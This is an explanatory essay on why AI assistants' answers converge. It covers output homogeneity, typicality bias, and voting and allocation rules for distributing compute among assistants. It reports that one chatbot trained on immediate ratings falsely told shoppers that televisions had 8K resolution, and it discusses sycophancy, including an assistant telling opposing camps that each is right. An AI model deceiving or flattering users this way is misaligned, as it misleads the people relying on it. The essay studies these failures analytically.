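In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They used another model to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two answers with very similar meanings get a similarity score near 1, while answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

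Among the 25 models described in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Any two answers to one request share a subject, so they would score as more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differed. The researchers instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.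 In the original study, at least 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, so the models did converge, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the ideas directly. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% in data from the original study. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, though. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might just be reproducing human habits.

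Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three volunteer-written answers, and had 23 open models answer each request 50 times.

| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

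The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because no volunteer was asked to answer 50 times. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where small models often wrote gibberish, which counts as variety. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap in variety between one model's answers and those of different people.

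### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the sameness to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and measured how predictable each answer was to a base model.

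Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating, compared with about 41% for an answer one standard deviation less predictable, a difference of 17 points with one base model and 19 with another. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. That evidence is weaker because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets.

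Matching answers on correctness doesn't match them on clarity. Clear writing is often predictable, so some of this preference may be for something useful. But it could still reduce variety when many answers are equally good. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for predictability, with weight $\alpha$, to the reward in the standard formula for RLHF. Training then turns the base model's probability for each equally good answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, into

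$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 3, a value chosen for illustration, the trained model tells them 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time. Raters have no favourite among the jokes apart from familiarity, yet the rarest one almost disappears.

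Reallocating resources between systems would also spread predictability. Suppose assistant A's answers are on average more predictable than B's by a fifth of a standard deviation. On the HelpSteer figures, A would win about 52% of votes, and after ten rounds of the replicator rule it would have twice B's share. This preference for predictable answers would work against any liking for new assistants, although a voter could enjoy a fresh style and still prefer conventional sentences.

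Models may still be able to give unusual answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers along with the probability of each, the variety of their creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Most users won't write such prompts, so a pooled vote would still mostly compare the models' usual answers.

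AI judges could make the problem worse by rewarding the predictable style they had learned themselves. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of small models. Training made the models' own stories 7% to 9% more predictable in one family and about 24% more predictable in the other. But when the models judged pairs of stories, training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. Because the study used only ten story prompts, it couldn't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

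### Which stage of training removes variety

Researchers noticed early that chatbots wrote less varied text than the base models they came from. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found this in short texts about the computer scientist Grace Hopper. Both models got the facts right, but the base model varied its wording and sentence structure more. Many researchers blamed preference training, though later work suggests its role is smaller and less consistent.

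Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the base model Olmo 3 through three training routes. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Route | Supervised training | Preference training | Rewards for checkable answers | Variety left |
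|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning to imitate example answers, nearly all of which came from two other AI models. The Instruct model's examples came from more sources, so it had more variety left for preference training to remove. Even the 23-point loss doesn't reflect human approval alone, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs.

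*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the same researchers, also shows that the effect on variety depends on the training method and data. When a model summarised news articles after supervised training on another kind of text, its summaries had a variety score of 0.46. Preference training with a method called PPO cut the score to 0.21, while another method, KTO, cut it only to 0.41. When the supervised training had used news articles, the score was about 0.30 with or without preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either too varied for their purpose or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data.

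Sameness, like sycophancy, can therefore spread when developers train new models on a popular assistant's answers. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from many models, which becomes harder as fewer assistants survive.

### Retraining on the outputs people pick

In the case of a model retrained on its own popular outputs, Ferbach and colleagues proved exactly what remains. At each round the model produces $K$ candidates, a person picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. An output $x$ that makes up a fraction $p_t(x)$ of the model's production then changes according to

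$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\, w_t(x)\, p_t(x),$$

where $w_t(x)$ is the chance that a person picks $x$ over $K-1$ rivals drawn from the model's current output. An output that wins more often than the average of $1/K$ becomes more common. People pick each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward.

Suppose an image model produces 30% landscapes, 10% portraits and 60% diagrams, and shows two pictures at a time. People like landscapes and portraits equally, and prefer either to a diagram two times in three, so $e^r$ is 2 for landscapes and portraits and 1 for diagrams. In the first round, a landscape is paired with another landscape or a portrait 40% of the time, and is chosen half of those times. It is paired with a diagram 60% of the time, and is chosen two thirds of those times. Its chance of being chosen is $0.4 \times \tfrac12 + 0.6 \times \tfrac23 = 0.6$. The landscapes'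 share is multiplied by twice that chance, or 1.2, so it rises from 30% to 36%.

| Round | Landscapes | Portraits | Diagrams | Average of $e^r$ | Variance of $e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 52% | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 59% | 20% | 21% | 1.79 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

Average approval of the pictures rises towards its maximum of 2, and the variance in approval eventually falls to zero. But landscapes stay three times as common as portraits throughout, because the model ends up with its original mix of top-rated outputs, as Ferbach and colleagues proved. In practice, this preserves little diversity, because exact ties in approval are rare.

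In a test on small photographs of ten kinds of object, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images that a classifier recognised as airplanes. Within ten rounds of retraining, the model produced almost only airplanes.

Adding original material to every round limits the loss. If half of the training data in the example always had the original mix of pictures, landscapes and portraits would level off at a combined 48% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth did, they would level off at 83%. When Ferbach and colleagues rewarded the classifier's confidence and used real photographs for two thirds of the data, the ten kinds of object stayed about equally common, and the average reward still rose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data may not be enough if some people deliberately pick bad outputs.

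Changes in people's tastes could change which pictures win. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions moved towards those of a biased AI writing assistant. If people similarly came to like the diagrams they saw most often, diagrams could replace the other pictures in the example, even though people preferred those at first.

### When narrowing removes bad answers

Some of the lost variety is worth losing, since a model that gives 16 different answers to a sum gives at least 15 wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers; the rest came from removing mistakes. The share that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics problems, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems.

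Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, go further and argue that only variety among good answers has much practical value. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and counted a program only if it ran without errors and behaved differently from the others. By this measure, models with preference training produced more variety than base models and those with only supervised training. The result was the same for stories, though an AI judge rated their quality and similarity.

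Preference-trained models produced more duplicates among their working programs, but they also produced many more working programs. As an invented example, a base model might write 8 working programs that all do different things, while a preference-trained model writes 24 that do 15 different things. The second model would give the user a wider choice even though it repeats itself more.

That argument is strongest where a bad answer is easy to recognise. On creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues' fully trained models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons by an AI judge, but the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A person who wants one story is better off, but a magazine that receives a thousand stories from people using the same model may not be. On a set of contested questions about values, where no answer key can show which views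 are mistaken, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety.

Narrowing also makes errors harder to notice. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on school mathematics by 24 percentage points, but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because it was already right 93% of the time. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate, because the models kept repeating the misconception. A user who checks an answer by asking again may mistake a repeated error for confirmation.

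Voters who see one pair of answers at a time can reject a bad story, but they can't tell when a good one resembles a thousand others. A pooled vote can therefore remove bad answers effectively without giving any assistant a reason to vary its good ones.

### What the public loses when one assistant takes over

Davey and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how much variety depends on keeping several assistants. If ten assistants have equal shares, two users who make the same request get the same assistant 10% of the time. The expected similarity of their answers is then $0.1 \times 0.857 + 0.9 \times 0.750 = 0.761$.

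| How the assistants share users | Chance that two users get the same assistant | Expected similarity of their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with equal shares | 10% | 0.761 |
| Three with 67%, 22% and 11% | 51% | 0.804 |
| One with all users | 100% | 0.857 |
| Two people answering instead | n/a | 0.657 |

The gap between AI and human answers is 0.10 with ten equal assistants and 0.20 with one. By this measure, about half of the lost variety would come from one assistant taking over, and the other half is already missing because different models resemble each other. This split is approximate because the scores don't translate directly into numbers of ideas. It also assumes that the ten assistants differ as much as the 23 models did on average. If votes had already pushed them all towards the same familiar style, keeping ten would preserve less variety.

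### When voters can see what is popular

Approval can also concentrate on a few systems because people follow one another's choices. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they didn't know. Some participants could see what earlier participants had downloaded, and others couldn't. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality only partly determined which songs succeeded.

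*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true order of popularity and showed people the false ranking. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

If voters could see an assistant's rank, an early lead gained by luck might therefore last. Suppose two assistants are equally good, one gets slightly ahead by chance, and its visible lead then brings it 52% of the votes each month. After 20 months it has 83% of the processors. If the centre started again, the other assistant would be just as likely to win. Collecting more votes wouldn't correct the result, because every voter would be responding to the same ranking.

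Arena's blind votes avoid much of this. A centre that measured approval by use couldn't avoid it, since people know which assistant they are opening and may have chosen it because their friends use it. Assistants may also be more prone to concentration than songs. Someone can download ten songs, but most people probably rely on one or two assistants.

For the same reason, an AI market dominated by a few products isn't good evidence that people strongly prefer them. Defaults, prices, employers' contracts and the trouble of moving saved conversations can all keep people using a product. OpenAI's restrictions and defaults, for example, partly caused GPT-4o's low use before its removal. Even where approval is the cause, market share is a poor measure of its strength. An assistant with 90% of users might be far better than its rival, or it might have won 55% of the votes for 11 rounds in a row.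 Blind comparisons by a random sample of users would help to distinguish these cases. If the sample splits evenly between the two assistants, something other than the quality of the answers is keeping the leader ahead.

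## Voting and allocation rules that change what is selected

If people like being agreed with, any rule that counts their votes straight after an answer will favour agreement. But a computing centre can choose whether to give every processor to one assistant and whether to average the votes of people who want opposite things, because these depend on its rules rather than on human taste.

### Rating after the consequences

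Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when judges learn how advice turned out before they rate it. Their chatbot helped shoppers choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so a shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution had to ask. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on hindsight ratings, given after the judge learned more about how the purchase turned out. During training, an AI model played both shopper and judge.

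As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated shoppers grew more satisfied but made worse decisions. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The hindsight version said that none of the three had it.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with pre-written answers from the two versions, 100 people for each. A decision scored −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

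| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Suppose both versions start with half of the processors, and the centre applies the replicator rule each month, using each version's average rating as its multiplier. After ten months, the misleading version has 53% of the processors with immediate ratings and 3% with hindsight ratings. Its slight lead in immediate ratings could easily be chance. The shoppers wanted the same things in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from when they voted.

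A centre often can't wait for real outcomes, so Liang and colleagues had an AI model simulate them in training. The simulation can contain errors without rewarding the chatbot for lying, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. For example, if the chatbot falsely says a television is 8K, the television in the simulation still isn't 8K. But a simulator that is wrong about pensions would still reward bad pension advice.

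Hindsight did much less for sycophancy. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. Any improvement is encouraging, since the researchers had trained the models only on shopping. But a shopper learns for certain whether a television has 8K resolution, while someone who followed flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn that an apology would have worked better. People in the study who bought nothing also received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

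### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging is a way of counting votes that rewards approval from people who normally disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest version, which ranks each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 60% of voters belong to one political camp and 40% to another. Assistant A is approved by 90% of the larger camp and 30% of the smaller one, while Assistant B is approved by 62% of each. A ranks first on overall approval, with 66% to B's 62%, but B ranks first under bridging because its lowest approval rate in either camp is 62%, compared with 30% for A.

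The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. It works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone, by predicting rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r(u,n) = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

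Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so the product $f_u f_n$ is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they aren't. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note. If only one side likes a note, the product accounts for most of its high ratings and $i_n$ stays low.

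Bridging can improve what people see. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta found in internal experiments that favouring comments with positive reactions from diverse users made content less polarising and reduced views of bullying comments. But bridging can also suppress accurate information that one side rejects. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report that found 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never won enough agreement to be published. An assistant that corrected a false belief popular with one side could lose processors in the same way.

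The operator also has to decide which disagreements count. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differed along a second scale, largely independent of left and right, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a model with one scale can't show that people at one end of the second scale supported them.

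Bridging also needs enough raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters explained the gap. They cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

Everyone who rates a note reads the same text, but an AI assistant can tell left-wing users that they are right and then tell right-wing users the same. Both camps would approve, so the assistant would do very well under bridging. A centre could prevent this by having both camps judge the same answers. Even then, bridging would only work against traits the chosen camps disagree about. If both like a confident tone, or advice that takes the user's side in a family quarrel, those traits will still spread.

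### Keeping groups of raters apart

A centre could instead keep a separate score for each group of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single score can hide differences between electorates. In its first electorate, 60% of voters rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten different rankings, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models splits the vote identically in both electorates, so Bradley-Terry scores put a, b and c on top in both. If the centre keeps only those three, everyone in the second electorate keeps their favourite, but 40% of voters in the first are left with the three models they like least.

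Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for this. A list of the top $k$ models fails if more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. The first electorate's list of three fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. In simulations based on Arena votes, with users grouped by type of prompt, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed at some list lengths unless the simulated users within each group were highly varied. Two alternative methods passed at every length, but they need several comparisons from the same person, and Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each.

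Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such groups in about 89,000 Arena votes that picked a winner. They fitted separate rankings by language and type of task, then chose five that together covered over 96% of votes, meaning that at least one of the five predicted the winner with a set level of confidence. A single global ranking covered 21%. The comparison favors the five rankings because each vote needs to fit only one of them. Two exactly opposite rankings with widely spaced scores would cover every vote, even if people had voted at random. The data also don't identify voters, so they can't be used to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's votes.

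Developers can also separate groups during training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-served group. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, training on a single reward gave the majority a win rate of 55.1% and the minority 45.1%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The max-min method raised both rates, to 57.5% and 60.0%. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also separated groups, in a controlled setting without noise, and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the max-min method remains fair when the minority is very small, and *APPA* (2026) warns that training only for the worst-served group may stall once that group improves.

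Separate scores for each camp protect minority tastes, but they could make sycophancy worse, because an assistant that competes for one camp's votes has more to gain by telling that camp what it wants to hear.

### Rewarding assistants for being different

Designers of evolutionary algorithms have long tried to stop populations from becoming uniform. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys mathematical proofs about which methods prevent this. In one test problem, the candidate solutions are strings of zeros and ones, and the two best are all zeros and all ones. Ordinary selection usually finds only one, because descendants of the first string to reach a best solution take over the population. Banning exact duplicates doesn't solve this, since near-copies take over instead.

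Fitness sharing works better. It divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates:

$$f_{\text{shared}}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_y \mathrm{sh}(x,y)},$$

where $\mathrm{sh}(x,y)$ runs from 0 for candidates with too little in common to 1 for identical ones, and the sum includes $x$ itself. With three or more candidates and one newcomer at a time, the algorithm finds both solutions efficiently.

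Suppose assistants A and B are practically identical and 60% of voters approve of each, while 50% approve of a quite different assistant, C. If the centre divides processors in proportion to approval, C gets 29%. Fitness sharing would split the approval for similar assistants between them, so A and B would count as 30% each and C would get 45%. It would also stop a developer from gaining processors by entering the same assistant under many names.

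Sharing can overcorrect, though. Sudholt describes cases in which a successful group produces so many offspring at once that sharing pushes all of them out, including the best solution. A centre would also need a good measure of similarity. If the measure compared formatting, a developer could make an ordinary assistant look unusual by adding a few odd headings.

Quality-diversity algorithms sort candidates by kind and keep the best of each, so a candidate competes only with others of its kind. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses judgements of similarity to define the kinds. In its image experiment, an AI model trained on human judgements looked at three images at a time and decided which of two was more like the third. Fifty people compared the resulting sets of images with sets generated in the usual way and selected by a program for matching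 the prompt. They preferred the new sets 58.4% of the time and the others 31.9%, and found the new sets more diverse 66.7% of the time and the others 24.8%. Both methods produced sets that matched the prompts about equally well.

People liked variety when they could see it, so a centre could sometimes show voters two sets of answers side by side, each from a different mix of assistants.

An algorithm can also replace candidates that become too alike. In Hall and Yaman's *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), five people rated 15 images in each of 25 generations. Whenever two images were too similar, the program replaced one with a new random image that it had first tried to improve automatically. Of the 17 new images, 14 scored above their generation's average, and the 17 averaged 0.67 points higher on a ten-point scale. The raters may have liked the novelty,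 since a separate test found that the automatic improvement made no reliable difference to how much people liked an image. Afterwards, 31 other people preferred the best evolved images to random ones 60% of the time. Selection still worked with this rule, but the study had no run that allowed near-duplicates, so it can't show how much variety or quality the rule added.

### Floors, caps and separate pools

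A computing centre can protect variety more simply by limiting each assistant's share of the processors. A floor guarantees each assistant some processors, and a cap limits how many one assistant can have. The following example applies different rules to the same ratings. Four assistants each start with a quarter of the processors. Voters approve of A's answers 80% of the time, B's 70%, C's 60% and D's 50%. A endorses 50% of users' false claims, B 40%, C 20% and D 10%. These numbers are invented so that the more sycophantic assistants get more approval.

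The compounding rule applies the replicator rule each month, with approval rates as multipliers. The cap limits any assistant to a 40% share and distributes the excess to the others in proportion to their shares. Under the floor rule, the centre splits a fifth of the processors equally each month and allocates the rest using the compounding rule. The table shows the shares after ten months.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | False claims endorsed, on average |
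|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, votes ignored | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Winner takes all | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Proportional, compounding | 75% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 46% |
| Compounding with a 40% cap | 40% | 40% | 17% | 3% | 40% |
| Compounding with a floor | 47% | 25% | 16% | 12% | 38% |
| Proportional, starting afresh each month | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% | 33% |

Every rule that uses the votes raises the average above 30%, because these voters reward sycophancy. The rules differ only in how far they let it spread. They would limit the spread of a good trait in the same way. If A were popular because it was the most accurate, the cap would leave 60% of the processors with less accurate assistants.

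Both limits can also be abused. A developer could get around the cap by releasing A under two names, unless the centre counted similar assistants as one. A floor would encourage junk entries, and if every assistant were guaranteed 5%, 20 entrants would use up the whole budget. The centre would therefore need an admission test, and whoever set it would have power over what the public could choose.

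The centre could divide the budget into separate pools before anyone votes. It might reserve some processors for coding, some for medical questions and some for personal advice, so that an assistant that wins votes by being comforting can't take processors from one that is good at medicine. Evolutionary algorithms do something similar with island models, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Sudholt notes that this separation slows the spread of a successful type and can prevent or at least delay uniformity. But each pool would have fewer votes than the whole scheme, so luck would affect its results more.

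### Random checks by experts

Experts could also check a random sample of answers, which would add some pressure toward factual correctness, honesty and safety. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research which found that preference votes tend to reward apparent helpfulness and only weakly reward those three qualities.

The value of audits depends on how often experts and ordinary users disagree about AI answers, which a centre would have to measure for its own voters and topics. Research on news is only a rough guide. Andreou and Sirivianos cite one study in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news, and another in which crowds' ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to scientists'. If AI answers follow the same pattern, audits would add more on technical questions than on current affairs.

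Improving targeting accuracy by replacing votes one for one with expert verdicts would take many experts. If voters correctly tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones 55% of the time and experts 95% of the time, replacing a tenth of the votes raises accuracy only to 59%. Reaching 70% would mean replacing more than a third.

Using audits to correct the approval scores would be cheaper. Suppose experts check 400 randomly chosen answers from each assistant. If a fifth of an assistant's answers are wrong, the audit will usually estimate its error rate to within 4 percentage points, however many votes the public has cast. In the example of four assistants, the experts could check a sample of conversations in which users make false claims. The centre could then subtract one point of approval for each percentage point of false claims an assistant endorses. A and B would fall to 30, while C and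 D would score 40. This would reverse the spread of sycophancy, which the cap and the floor only slowed. After ten months of compounding, C and D would each have 47% of the processors, and the average rate of endorsing false claims would fall from 30% to 17%.

The selection has to be random and secret, or developers could have their assistants take more care with the answers that experts will see. The experts also need time to look things up, since they may be as easily impressed by a fluent answer as anyone else. Even then, audits would miss much social sycophancy, which often involves no fact that experts could check. The centre would also have to choose the experts and decide how many points to deduct for an error, and it couldn't base those decisions on voters' approval alone.
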